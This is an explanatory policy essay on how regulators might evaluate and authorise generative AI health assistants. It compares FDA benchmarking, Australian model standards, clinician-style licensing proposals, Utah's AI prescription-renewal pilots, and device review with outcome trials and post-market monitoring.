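The NICE example of the man whose GP surgery has a broken ECG machine would test escalation and clinical knowledge, since the correct answer is emergency referral. If the case left out when his pain stopped, it would also test whether the assistant asks, because the correct advice depends on the answer. Rewriting his complaint in halting English would test performance across groups, and the answer key would stay the same. But NICE has no recommendation on how to tell a frightened man that he needs an ambulance, or on what the assistant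 should do if he asks it to write a sick note instead.

Guidelines could support a large part of such a test, and the FDA seems to expect them to. Innolitics reports that, under the principles in the paper, a scoring rubric should either be grounded in guidelines or be validated by experts. The elements that no guideline covers still matter a great deal. For example, an assistant could reproduce every recommendation in the chest pain guideline but stop applying it when a patient objects to going to hospital.

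The FDA may not have a common exam in mind. Wilson Sonsini notes that the agency contemplates both published tests and tests that a maker develops for its own device. Hall Render adds that makers would specify the scope, rubrics and criteria for success in advance. Crowell & Moring notes that makers would not have to cover all ten elements for every device. Under those terms, makers could give two chest pain assistants different tests with different pass marks, much as happens in device review now, and the comparability that Innolitics looks forward to would largely disappear. The FDA would have to standardize at least a core set of cases for each type of product to keep results comparable.

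### Five ways to confirm the result

A good benchmark score may not carry over to real use, as the FDA acknowledges. It therefore discusses five methods of clinical confirmation, which Innolitics lists in rising order of rigour and exposure to patients. For a chest pain assistant they might look like this:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the assistant on the recorded words of past patients. It might take a thousand old calls to a nurse-run telephone line and compare the assistant's advice with what the patients turned out to have. Where real data is thin, the maker could add some synthetic cases.
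2. In a shadow deployment, the assistant works on live calls, but nobody on the call sees its advice. The maker records the advice and examines it afterwards.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients and talk to the assistant. Candidates for a US medical licence used to face a similar test.
4. In clinician adjudication, doctors review the assistant's output on real cases. They may or may not know which advice came from software.
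5. In a prospective study, real patients use the assistant under a plan fixed beforehand. The strongest version is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets it.

The first two methods are by far the cheapest, but they don't capture how people behave with the product. A patient answers the questions a nurse asks, and might tell a chatbot either less or more. Shadow deployment is also awkward for a product that people use alone at home, because there is no other adviser for it to shadow. Actors do hold a conversation with the product, but they follow a script and aren't ill. Only a prospective study can show whether people take the advice and benefit from it.

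The FDA would not require a prospective study in every case. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency is asking how makers should choose and justify a method, and how large the studies should be. Wilson Sonsini adds that when a product helps a doctor rather than working alone, it may be right to measure the doctor and the software together.

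The exam's supporters see this second stage, the trial, as an answer to the complaint that nobody would let a doctor practise after passing only a written test. It also makes the proposal more expensive. If every product that ranks high on the grid needs a trial, the exam mainly serves to screen out weak products before anyone pays for a trial. That would still be useful, since patients in the trial would be exposed only to products that had already passed a test of the basics.

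### The model as an ingredient

Epstein proposes a narrower exam. Australian clinicians use transcription tools, inbox assistants and decision-support products built on AI models, and in Epstein's experience vendors rarely tell them which model a product uses. Epstein calls the model an unseen ingredient and suggests that the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's regulator of medicines and devices, treat it as one.

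The precedent is the TGA's list of permitted ingredients, which are the only ones a company may use in what Australian law calls listed medicines. For AI, the regulator would set a minimum standard on local rules, such as a minimum accuracy and a maximum rate of confident errors. Vendors could build clinical products on any model that met it. The standard would supplement evaluation of the product. Epstein accepts that a permitted ingredient does not make a medicine safe.

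The analogy with medicines is imperfect. Listed medicines are mostly vitamins, minerals and herbal products, and companies can generally sell them without the TGA assessing each one first, so much of the protection comes from the list of permitted ingredients. A clinical assistant carries more risk than a vitamin tablet, and a vendor's instructions change a model's behaviour more than a tablet's formulation changes the effect of vitamin C. Product evaluation is therefore the stronger part of the proposal, and a regulator that adopted the list but neglected the evaluation would lose much of the benefit.

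Epstein acknowledges that AusClinBench would need more than a review of its answer keys before it could fill this role. An organization would have to hold the unpublished questions, set the threshold before anyone knew the results, and re-test models as rules change. The standard would also cover much less than the FDA's ten elements. It would test knowledge of local rules and, through the confident-error rate, some of the ability to express uncertainty. Epstein also discloses running a consultancy that could sell advice on assuring clinical AI.

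The Australian proposal is closer to an entrance exam than the FDA's paper is in one respect, because it has the regulator set a single pass mark for everybody.

### Testing the model or the product

The FDA would test the "final user-facing device", while Epstein would test the model inside it. In AusClinBench, a model's accuracy changed by up to 36 percentage points depending on whether it was given the rule. The device could therefore score higher or lower than the model alone.

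Suppose the regulator sets an ingredient standard that requires the underlying model to score at least 90% with no more than 10% confident errors, and also requires the finished product to score 90%. These figures are hypothetical. A vendor builds an assistant on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which fails the ingredient standard because it scored 79.6% on AusClinBench without reference material, with 18.2% confident errors. But the vendor's product looks up the current Australian Immunisation Handbook before it answers. One unpublished AusClinBench question concerns a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. All 28 models got it wrong unaided, 25 by giving the previous Australian rule, but all answered correctly when given the current clause. Since every model scored at least 90% overall when given the relevant clause, the vendor's product would probably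 pass the finished-product test, provided its search reliably found the right text.

Another vendor chooses GPT-6 Astra Pro, the top scorer on AusClinBench, which meets the ingredient standard. The vendor loads its product with a library of review articles and instructs the model to rely on them. A doctor asks how long a 17-year-old Aboriginal patient needs preventive antibiotics after one episode of rheumatic fever that did not damage the heart. Without the library, the model correctly gives the current minimum of five years. But the library contains the 2017 article that gives ten years. If the product follows its library, the patient will have penicillin injections until the age of 27 instead of 22. With enough articles like that one, the product would fail even though its model is approved.

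The evidence for the first case is stronger than for the second. Epstein supplied the models with the 2017 text by mistake and discarded the results on discovering the error, so AusClinBench doesn't show how many would have followed it. The best evidence comes from the Google-led study described earlier, in which every model scored lower with an outdated monograph than it did unaided. The 26 AusClinBench questions that models got wrong only when given the correct clause are weak evidence. They make up 0.8% of the total and could easily be due to chance, since two identical runs of one model differed on 2.8% of answers.

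Testing the product gives the right result in both cases, which is a strong reason to make that test the legal requirement. A standard for the underlying model would also exclude many usable models. With a threshold of 90%, only two of the 28 would have qualified, both made by OpenAI. That would be a serious drawback for a clinic that wanted a cheaper assistant with a good search tool.

The ingredient standard is still useful because there are far fewer models than products, so a regulator could test each model once and publish the result for every vendor and clinic to use. A model's score without a search tool also gives some idea of what happens when the tool fails. If a search finds nothing, the product has to rely on what the model learned in training, and an answer of "I don't know" is then much safer than a made-up dose. AusClinBench did not test products that retrieve the wrong clause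 or none at all. A product exam could do so by asking some questions with the search tool switched off and others with an outdated guideline planted in the library.

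## The case for licensing AI systems as clinicians are licensed

Even the toughest product exam tests one version of an assistant on cases written in advance. Doctors sit such exams too, but patients have other reasons to trust them. A newly licensed doctor has usually spent four years at medical school and at least a year treating patients in a hospital, under senior doctors who could catch mistakes. If the doctor later proves dangerous, a state board can take the licence away. Supporters of licensing want AI systems to go through something like this whole process.

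American states built that sequence in response to a disorderly market. Bressman (2026) recounts in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that licensing emerged in the late nineteenth century, when patients had to choose among unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies. The Flexner Report of 1910 then showed how much medical schools varied, and the reforms that followed gave every state board fairly consistent requirements to rely on. Bressman, a doctor and researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks medical AI is now where medicine was before those reforms.

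### The parts of a licence

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025), an article in JAMA Internal Medicine, contains the most detailed comparison. Its table, republished by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, pairs each part of a clinician's licence with a counterpart for AI. The first two columns below condense that table, and the third is an assessment of how things stood in early December 2026.

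| Part of a doctor's licence | Proposed counterpart for AI | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited medical degree | None | Developers choose their own training data and methods, and nobody accredits them |
| National exams | "AI national board examinations" on defined competencies | Many benchmarks, but no legally required pass mark |
| Supervised training | A supervised pilot at an accredited "implementation center" | Pilots such as Utah's, but no accredited centres |
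| Scope of practice | A list of permitted functions, the patients they cover and how independently the system may act | Partial equivalents in a device's intended use and in Utah's agreements |
| Hospital privileges | A hospital committee decides which licensed functions to allow locally, and can withdraw them | Some hospitals have AI committees, but no licence for them to work from |
| Continuing assessment | A yearly rerun of updated benchmarks, plus reports on clinical performance | Monthly reports in Utah, but no regular re-examination |
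| Discipline | A board that can demand fixes, suspend or revoke a licence, and publish its decisions | No such board, though regulators can end a pilot or act against an unsafe device |

The first row pairs a doctor's degree and exams with exams alone, which leaves the degree without an equivalent. Accreditation of medical schools gives outsiders a say in what future doctors learn, as well as in what they must show at the end of their training. A true equivalent would let a regulator inspect how the developer trained the foundation model.

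Scope of practice is probably the easiest part of clinician licensing to apply to AI systems. A licence could let a chest pain assistant take a history and send people to hospital but forbid it to tell anyone with current pain to stay at home, whereas an exam produces a single result for the whole product. The licensing board could widen the assistant's scope later if it did well.

Supervised practice costs more because somebody has to pay the supervisors, but it exposes the assistant to cases that no question writer thought of. For example, a supervising doctor could notice that the assistant had missed the cause of the swollen ankles in the 87-year-old woman described earlier.

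The table also makes liability depend on how independently the system works. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable where the licence is restricted or the function is high-risk, but liability would shift to the developer where the system works more independently on lower-risk functions. This seems sensible because it gives doctors a reason to check the output and developers a reason not to ask for independence too early.

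### What to license, and who would do it

Three other proposals borrow from licensing. Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal published one in JAMA Health Forum. Patel works on digital health regulation at Google and previously led the FDA's digital health work, and Blumenthal is at Harvard's school of public health. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published another, on systems that plan and carry out care without human supervision, in JAMA on 29 April 2026. The third is the Cicero Institute's model bill for state legislatures, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), in a version dated 17 August.

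The proposals differ in what they would license. Bressman and colleagues propose that a developer get a licence for the base model, according to *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025). In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman describes licensing a specific model for a defined scope in a particular setting, such as a rural health centre that has lost most of its doctors. The Cicero bill would license the company that runs the service.

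A licence for the base model would not cover whatever the seller adds, and neither does Epstein's list of permitted ingredients. Bergman makes a similar point about a White House order on reviewing frontier models, saying that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". Licensing each deployment would cover the seller's additions, but it could require a separate supervised trial for every clinic that wanted the same product. If the company holds the licence, the state can fine it and patients can sue it. But a company licence alone does little to establish that the product works, so the bill has to rely on what happens during a trial period.

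Supporters of licensing also disagree about the exam. Bergman and colleagues would require an AI system to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three USMLE Steps, plus any relevant specialty exams. Bressman argues that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", because a model can excel at the questions and still invent facts, flatter the user or answer unpredictably in practice. Since language models exceeded the ordinary pass mark years ago, Bressman is probably right that the USMLE would keep few current models out. Bressman and colleagues still want an entrance test, but one designed for the ways software fails. A guideline-derived exam with near-misses and reworded questions would be a step toward such a test.

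Patel and Blumenthal's proposal is less specific. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that they would have AI tools take traditional certification exams, work under expert clinicians as in a residency, and go through retraining and recertification. They accept that this would need new organisations with the medical and technical skill to train the tools. These organisations would be closer to accredited medical schools than anything in the other proposals. They say the FDA could certify the tools, or a new public-private board could have the power to certify and decertify them.

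They also call their plan "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism", and say existing device frameworks are ill equipped for generative AI. Google makes models that would need certification under this plan and that device law might otherwise cover, so it has a commercial interest in which rules apply. The argument doesn't depend on that interest, since Bressman and colleagues reach much the same view of device law. But the proposal leaves open whether the new board would add to the FDA's powers or replace them.

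Both university groups want a national standard. Bressman and colleagues propose a federal digital licensing board. The FDA would still assess systems before sale, and state medical boards would handle much of the discipline. Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight inside the federal health department. Developers' fees would fund the office, and its certification would bind the states, which would be limited to matters such as supervision and enforcement.

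### The Cicero bill

The Cicero Institute argues that rural hospitals are closing and patients are waiting too long, while unregulated consumer apps fill the gap. It says a state licence would bring AI into a system with insurance and accountability. The bill requires a licensed company to make the patient's interest its first duty, bans advertising during consultations, and lets the state suspend or revoke the licence.

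The proposal requires a licence for software that acts fully on its own, and for software that gives advice on critical or urgent conditions that people rely on in place of professional judgement. Software that only gives information is exempt for any condition, and so is software that advises on chronic or other non-critical conditions. A chest pain assistant for the public would therefore probably need a licence, but a chatbot that explains what angina is would not.

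Every new licence would be provisional, normally for at least two years. The state could limit patient numbers and location, or require doctors to review a set number of cases. To get a full licence, the company would have to show that its system met or exceeded human benchmarks. This resembles a medical residency, except that the limits on patient numbers and location would not apply to consenting patients whose doctor attests to one of several kinds of high need, including severe or multiple chronic illnesses. These patients may have the most to gain from quicker access, but single-disease guidelines cover their care worst.

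The state would have 30 days to check that an application was complete and 90 more to decide, with a possible 30-day extension for ethics review. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional licence by swearing that it met the minimum requirements, whereas no medical board licenses a doctor because the board is behind on its paperwork. The provisional licence would last 90 days or until the state decided, whichever came first.

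The bill also makes restrictions harder to adopt than permissions. The governor would appoint a nine-member advisory board of four licensed clinicians, one member of the public and four people with expertise in fields such as health technology, ethics or patient safety. Any general rule that materially narrowed what licensed AI may do, or created a new barrier to entry, would need the votes of two-thirds of the board, or six members. The state's licensing director would also have to show in writing that substantial evidence of a safety risk supported the rule and that nothing less restrictive would work.

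Cicero presents this as protection against doctors who want to keep out competitors, a real risk when a profession helps to regulate its rivals. But the four clinicians could not pass a restriction even with the public member's vote, and any four members could block one. The provision explicitly names benchmarks, so a state that adopted the bill and later wanted a guideline exam with a pass mark would probably have to meet this requirement first. A licensing law could therefore make an entrance exam harder to introduce.

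### Utah's prescription pilot

No jurisdiction has adopted any of these plans in full, but Utah has tested parts of them. Its pilot with Doctronic, a company that offers a medical chatbot and video visits, lets AI renew prescriptions that a licensed professional originally wrote. The pilot covers nearly 200 common drugs, including blood pressure tablets, asthma inhalers, blood thinners and contraceptives, according to Deseret News (2026).

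A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the system checks the prescription against a national database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the medicine is working. If it finds no problems, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change the treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor.

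Legally, Utah's arrangement with Doctronic is closer to a promise not to prosecute than to a licence. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the state's licensing division agrees not to enforce certain rules while Doctronic keeps to the terms. The division also agrees not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. This removes the ordinary threat to the prescriber's licence, which is a large part of what makes licensing work. Patients can still sue, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

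Federal law is also uncertain. Representative Schweikert's bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe without a human signing off. Bressman reasons that if AI prescribing needs such a bill, its present legality is at best unsettled. Bressman also interprets the FDA's guidance to mean that Doctronic's system is a medical device. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

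Utah planned to reduce doctors' review of the AI's prescription renewals in three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. A state spokesperson told MedPage Today (2026) that the first phase covers the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication.

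The state has published clearer thresholds for a second company, Legion, whose system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they check before renewal, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they check afterwards. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Random checks follow each month.

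These pass marks are based on live patients instead of written cases, but meeting them is weak evidence that a system avoids rare errors. If a system made a dangerous mistake once in every thousand renewals, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250 and a 29% chance of seeing none in all 1,250. Agreement can also mislead, because a busy doctor who sees the software's answer first may simply approve it.

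The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, in a letter of 20 April signed by eleven of its fourteen members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that prescription renewals are not routine, because each one requires a fresh look at the dose, side effects and interactions. They warned that a patient who keeps renewing without this review may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

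The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to help review the data and future proposals, and reminded it that its role was advisory.

The reply answered the immediate safety concern better than the longer-term one. Having a doctor approve every renewal protects patients during the first phase, but the pilot aims to end that requirement. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that backed suspension, objected to designs in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". But Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, a system that asks every patient about side effects could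 be more thorough than the care it replaces. The right comparison is with what doctors actually do at renewal, not with the standard described in the board's letter.

The pilot's results so far cannot settle whether AI systems should be licensed as clinicians are. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the project, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the pilot was still in its first phase about three months after launch, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's analysis found that its disagreements with doctors posed at most "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system, but the state thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

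Utah has since expanded the programme, adding three pilots in October for first prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). The state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026), which partly provides the independent supervision that the first pilot lacked. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic's pilot in early October. That pilot's original twelve months ended later that month, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year.

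Bressman supports licensing but criticizes Utah's approach as "a haphazard template" in which companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and study performance after launch. Doctronic's proposal partly supports this criticism. Its main evidence of competence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by Doctronic's chief executive, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner. Utah's approach includes a narrow scope, supervised practice and the power to stop a pilot, but it lacks a common entry standard, and the board that disciplines human doctors can only advise.

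### Can software hold a licence?

The AMA says an AI system cannot hold a physician's license. It announced this policy in November, following others in June, when its delegates resolved, in the AMA's words, that AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". In its August framework, the AMA insists that doctors remain central to care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). Yet under an October framework on AI agents, AI could earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*).

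A new kind of licence would avoid part of the objection. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants treat patients under their own licences without being called physicians, and the Cicero bill similarly creates a separate class of provider. The June policy is harder to reconcile with licensing, because a system that prescribes on its own makes decisions, however the law describes it.

Bergman argues for allowing such systems because they could add capacity by handling a defined part of care with little supervision. If AI only helps existing clinicians, their number limits how many more patients they can see, and pushing them to see more may worsen burnout. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's digital health advisory committee, also told Craven that asking overstretched clinicians to audit every output was not realistic. Doctors have an economic interest in resisting such systems, as Cicero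 often points out, but that does not make them wrong about safety.

A deeper objection is that a passing score may be weaker evidence of competence in a model than in a new doctor. By the time a new doctor passes the USMLE, teachers have spent years watching that person examine patients, admit uncertainty and call for help, so the exam can leave those things out. A model may answer the same questions correctly without any of the habits that usually accompany the knowledge in a person. A supervised trial would help fill this gap, and in one respect it could do better than a residency, because the software can record every consultation for supervisors to read. But their observations would apply fully only to the version they watched, which the maker can replace overnight.

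Accountability is harder to reproduce. A careless doctor can lose a career, and that fear presumably makes many doctors more careful. Software can't be deterred this way, so a licensing system would have to put pressure on the company through insurance, lawsuits and the threat of losing the right to trade. That could work well if the law makes the company pay for the harm it causes. The Cicero bill weakens the pressure by capping damages for things like pain and suffering during the provisional period. It also requires a record of each version for auditors but exempts inaccessible outside components, such as another company's language model, even though that model may well be what failed.

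Suspending an AI system would also affect far more patients than suspending a doctor. When a board suspends a family doctor, perhaps two thousand patients need to find another one. If it suspended an AI system that treated a million people, all of them would lose it on the same day, so the board might hesitate. It could more easily use a power to narrow the system's scope or put doctors back in the process, provided doctors were available, but the rural health centre in Bergman's example has lost most of its doctors.

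## The case for relying on device review, trials and monitoring

Device regulators can already demand evidence before a product is sold and act against the product afterwards, so some specialists see little need for an exam or a licence. They disagree about which existing tools to rely on most. Some device lawyers and manufacturers trust the current review, while some clinical researchers think it requires too little evidence and want trials that measure patients' health. The FDA has also raised the possibility of letting products onto the market with less evidence and collecting the rest while people use them.

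### Verification and validation under new names

A device maker starts from design inputs, which are written requirements for what the device must do. The maker then verifies that the finished device meets those requirements and validates that it meets its users' needs. One requirement for a chest pain assistant might be that it tells anyone who currently has suspicious chest pain to call an ambulance. Before testing, the maker would set an acceptance criterion, such as correct answers on 495 of 500 test cases. Running those cases would be verification. Validation would include watching members of the public use the assistant to see whether they understand its advice.

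Lenz regards the FDA's benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially these two checks, and adds that acceptance criteria should come from the design inputs. That is a good argument against a single pass mark, because the right criterion depends on what the product is for. Using the same exam for an assistant for the public and one that helps cardiologists choose between two scans would test at least one of them on the wrong things. The public's assistant has to catch nearly every heart attack, even if that means sending some healthy people to hospital. The cardiologists' assistant needs to be right about the scans, and its users would notice if it missed something as obvious as a heart attack in progress.

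The medical imaging division of AdvaMed, a lobby group for device makers, told the FDA that the current framework was "likely sufficiently robust" for generative AI (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). AdvaMed pointed out that makers must already show how they control variation in a device's outputs before they can sell it. It thought new rules would be premature until regulators understood how companies were using the technology and had found a gap in the existing rules.

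The hard part is writing the requirements, or design inputs. Lenz complains that the FDA's paper never discusses how a maker should write them for a device whose outputs vary, and thinks this question arguably comes before any discussion of risk or testing. Existing device law doesn't settle the question either. The task looks manageable for a narrow product, and a clinical guideline could supply many of the requirements. A benchmark derived from guidelines could therefore give makers a shared set of requirements to use in ordinary device review, without a new kind of exam. But nobody has shown what a complete set of design inputs would look like for a chatbot that answers any health question.

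A further problem is that makers who build on another company's foundation model may not know how it works. The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, in what it calls a foundation model device master file. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared this to how a gel capsule manufacturer can tell the FDA what is in its capsules without telling the drug company that buys them. The scheme would fit the existing system well, but it would help only if the large AI companies chose to take part.

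### What the FDA has authorised so far

The existing rules have almost no record with generative AI. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but a spokesperson for the federal health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that none was a generative AI device. A handful of products have a breakthrough designation, including two that interpret chest X-rays and draft the reports. The designation gives a maker more contact with the FDA and priority review, but not permission to sell the product.

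One possible exception is a device from UpDoc, a company that uses AI agents to follow up with patients between visits. The device received clearance K253281 in December 2025, and Innolitics says it uses a language model. Innolitics and the spokesperson could both be right if the language model only conducts the conversation and fixed rules make the clinical decisions, because the FDA might then not count the device as generative. That is a guess, though, and without confirmation from the FDA's records, the spokesperson's statement is more reliable than Innolitics's.

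The "K" at the start of the number denotes the 510(k) route, so if Innolitics is right, a product with a language model has already reached the market by comparison with an existing device. If the spokesperson is right, the first generative assistant may have to go through the De Novo route, and the tests that the FDA accepts for it could shape what the agency asks of later products for years.

Companies also have reasons to avoid FDA review. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work, and that nobody wants to go first. The claim that present rules are sufficient is therefore a prediction, because most of these products have so far avoided them.

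### Patient outcomes first

A different objection is that device review and exams both measure the wrong thing. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for public evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for each device's name together with outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. They also searched for papers from the registered trials linked in the FDA's published summaries.

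| Public evidence found | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Main outcome centred on patients | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, only three measured patient outcomes. Another 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health, and three measured things like workflow. "We expected the evidence base to be thin. We did not expect three," Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials. Only nine had more than 500 participants, and only nine reported results for subgroups such as women or older people. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but three of the trials.

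The count probably makes the gap look wider than it is. The FDA's summaries were the main source of trial links, and some were not available in full, so the search could easily miss a trial that academics ran after a device went on sale. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite one large randomised trial of AI in breast screening. They acknowledge that makers may hold unpublished studies, and that their study did not compare AI devices with other devices, which often have little evidence too. But even if the search missed nine in ten devices with outcome studies, the true figure would be only about 2%.

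How much this matters depends on the product. If software measures the size of a heart chamber on a scan, doctors mostly need it to be accurate, and a trial that counted deaths would be an indirect way to detect a two-millimetre error. An AI health assistant affects patients through what they do after reading its advice, so accuracy is a weaker guide to how well it works. None of the 1,357 devices seems to have been a generative assistant, with the possible exception of UpDoc's, so the study describes how the FDA has treated other software and doesn't show how assistants perform.

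The 510(k) route is still a serious problem for anyone who says that device review is enough. A device with little clinical evidence can serve as the comparison for the next one, and that device for another. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that gaps in evidence pass down these chains. They also blame financial incentives for the gaps. Investors reward a start-up for getting clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not it improves anyone's health, so a company that runs a large trial spends money and time for little immediate return.

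One of their examples, the Epic Sepsis Model, is instead an argument for some test before sale, whether an exam or a device review. More than half of US hospitals had deployed the model, but in an outside test it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital. Hospitals had adopted it without FDA clearance, so it shows what can happen when nobody independent checks a product before widespread use.

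The study's criticism also applies to an exam. Like the 28 trials that measured a stand-in for health, a score on guideline-derived cases would be indirect evidence, since it shows whether the answers match the guideline, not whether anyone lives longer. A regulator that made such a score the main condition for sale would be requiring the kind of evidence that Abulibdeh and colleagues think the FDA already relies on too much.

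Their own plan still begins with something like an exam. Before clearance, a maker would have to test its device on existing data from a diverse set of patients and report the results by demographic group. Around the time of clearance, it would study safety and usability in at least 500 people in ordinary care. After clearance, it would run trials at several centres with at least 2,000 people, measuring outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. So even these critics would let some products reach patients before anyone knows whether they improve health.

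A trial of 2,000 people can detect only fairly large effects. Suppose 5% of people with chest pain suffer serious harm under usual care. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.5%. If the starting rate were 0.5%, a trial would need about 19,000 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting the same halving. Serious harm is rare among people who ask a chatbot about a sore chest, so an outcome trial of a public assistant would have to be very large or recruit people at unusually high risk.

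Trials can also be too slow. Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that a trial may finish after the software version it tested is obsolete. If a trial showed that one version improved patients' health, a benchmark could give some assurance that the next version had not lost the abilities that made it useful. The benchmark would then have a tested link to patients' health, which no guideline-derived benchmark described so far has.

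Abulibdeh and colleagues also propose that insurers pay according to demonstrated benefit. That might work for software that hospitals buy, but it would put little pressure on the developer of a free chatbot, because no insurer pays for it.

### Evidence after sale

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A maker might start selling its product with a good benchmark score and a small study instead of a large one. It would then keep checking the product in use, for example by having clinicians review a sample of its conversations.

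The best argument for relying on device review, trials and monitoring is that rare errors only show up across many conversations. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 cases has less than a 10% chance of revealing the fault. If the assistant has 500,000 conversations in its first month on sale, the fault will appear about fifty times, and a good monitoring system could find it within days. People who cannot get an appointment may also be better off with a decent assistant now than with a better-tested one in three years.

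The same arithmetic is an argument against the trade, because fifty people received dangerous advice. They were also not in a trial, which people agree to join and an independent committee can often stop. Someone who downloads an app with a government authorisation will probably assume that it has already been shown to work.

Monitoring also depends on someone noticing the harm. In a hospital, staff can compare an assistant's advice with what later happened to the patient. A person at home who is told to rest may close the app and die of a heart attack that night, and no one may ever connect the death to the advice. Clinicians who read a sample of conversations would catch some bad advice, but they would have to read a great many to find an error that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. The most important evidence about a chest pain assistant aimed at the public is therefore the hardest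 to collect after sale.

Drug regulators have long made a similar bargain. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition on preliminary evidence if the company carries out a further trial. It approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, on those terms in 2011. Trial results reported in 2019 showed no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. Software makers can collect data much faster and can switch a product off within hours. But once a product is earning money, its maker has less reason to hurry a study that might end that income.

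Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal authority to impose controls after sale. Current quality rules require a maker to verify a device again when it changes the design, but a generative product's performance may drift without any deliberate change. If the FDA relaxed its requirements before sale and Congress had not yet granted that authority, patients would face more uncertainty about these products, and makers might not have to monitor them.

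The bargain has some precedent in an older FDA guidance document on weighing benefits and risks, which already allows the agency to answer some remaining questions about effectiveness with data collected after sale. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to do so. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% had recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. This suggests that early monitoring would find problems even in products that went through ordinary review.

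The FDA has begun a more radical version in a pilot called TEMPO. According to MedTech Dive, companies in the pilot can collect data from real use without first getting the authorisation normally required before sale. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The results could show whether companies can gather useful evidence this way, though participants in a supervised pilot have more reason to report problems than a whole industry would.

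Hospitals and doctors worry about who will do the monitoring and who will pay for mistakes. In December 2025, the American Hospital Association told the FDA that existing device rules do not fully account for bias, invented facts and drift in AI products, and asked for standards that vendors would have to meet after deployment. The association also raised concerns about the cost of the infrastructure and staff needed to evaluate AI, according to 24x7, a magazine for people who manage medical equipment. A small rural hospital probably lacks the evaluation team that a teaching hospital may have.

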